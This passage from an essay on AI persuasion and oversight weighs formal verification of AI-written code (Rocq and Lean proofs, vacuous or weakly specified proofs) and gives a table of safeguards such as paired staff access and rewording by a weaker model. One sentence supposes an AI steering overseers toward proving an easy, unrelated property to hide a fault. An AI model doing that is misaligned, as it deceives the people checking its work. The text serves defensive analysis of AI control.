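OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. No person could check that by reading, but a program called Rocq checks each step, and a persuasive sentence in a proof would have no effect on it. A coarse evaluator therefore has to understand only what Claude proved and what it assumed. According to OpenNET, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

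But the guarantee holds only in a model of one kind of computer, running Linux with a fixed amount of memory and doing one thing at a time. It doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries, and a program that never crashes can still give a wrong answer.

Even a correct proof relies on other software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a compression program written by AI agents, which also proved that decompressing a compressed file recovers the original for data under one gigabyte. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the proved code, but they found one in the software that runs every program written in Lean, the language used for the proof. The tests also showed that a tiny file labeled as containing an enormous amount of data could crash a part that nobody had verified.

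A proof can also be valid but show very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used an earlier team's method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write programs with proofs. On one set of coding tasks, the proof checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of those had no formal guarantee about their results, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate description of what the program should do. In most cases, the checker had confirmed basic facts, such as that the program would eventually stop. The guarantees were missing largely because the example that the method gave the model had none.

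Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which required every proof to refer to a separate description. Even so, 11% to 15% of the proved programs failed hidden tests. One likely reason is that the description can be too weak. Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list, but its description requires only that the answer isn't negative. A program that always answers 0 would satisfy that description, even when the list is 5, 3 and 7 and the correct answer is 7.

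In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the results from Vempaty and colleagues support their point.

Deciding what to prove takes judgement, so a persuader can still influence it. An AI could recommend proving a property that is easy to prove but unrelated to the fault it is hiding. A minister may also give the phrase "formally verified" the same undeserved credit as "aerospace-grade". Many parts of a plan can't be checked this exactly. Engineers can prove that a dam calculation follows from the survey data, but not that the surveyors found every crack in the rock.

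### Which safeguards stop which kinds of persuasion?

Developers can also limit the damage if persuasion succeeds. One proposal would allow only designated staff, working in pairs, to talk to a new model, and would give them no control over the systems that run it. A persuaded employee would then have to persuade someone else before anything dangerous happened. This works best if persuasion weakens when people pass it on, as it did in several retelling experiments.

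Entries marked "tested" in the table are results from experiments, and the others are judgements based on how each safeguard works. Many experiments mixed several kinds of persuasion, so each result appears under the kind it mainly concerns.

| Safeguard | Tricks that need exact wording | Flattery, pressure and hidden aims | False or one-sided arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker model rewords everything | Would probably stop most | Tested on texts, not on readers' opinions: milder language | Would let most through |
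| Short, slow replies | Would leave less room for them | Would make it harder to build trust | Tested: political persuasion fell by 30% |
| Judges who read about ten words each | Would stop nearly all, if Christiano's guess is right | Would stop most | Would stop them only if someone asks the right questions |
| Labels on manipulative tactics | Would miss unfamiliar tricks | Tested: belief change fell by 78% | Would help only where the labels cover them |
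| General warnings and lessons about AI | Would probably help little | Might help | Tested: some protection |
| A second AI corrects false claims | Would probably help little | Might expose hidden aims | Tested: removed the effect of false cases for conspiracy theories |
| Tests and proofs | Would stop them on whatever point is checked | Would stop them on whatever point is checked | Would expose some false claims, but not a badly chosen test |
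| Staff who talk to the AI control nothing else | Would limit the damage | Would limit the damage | Would limit the damage, unless staff convince their colleagues |
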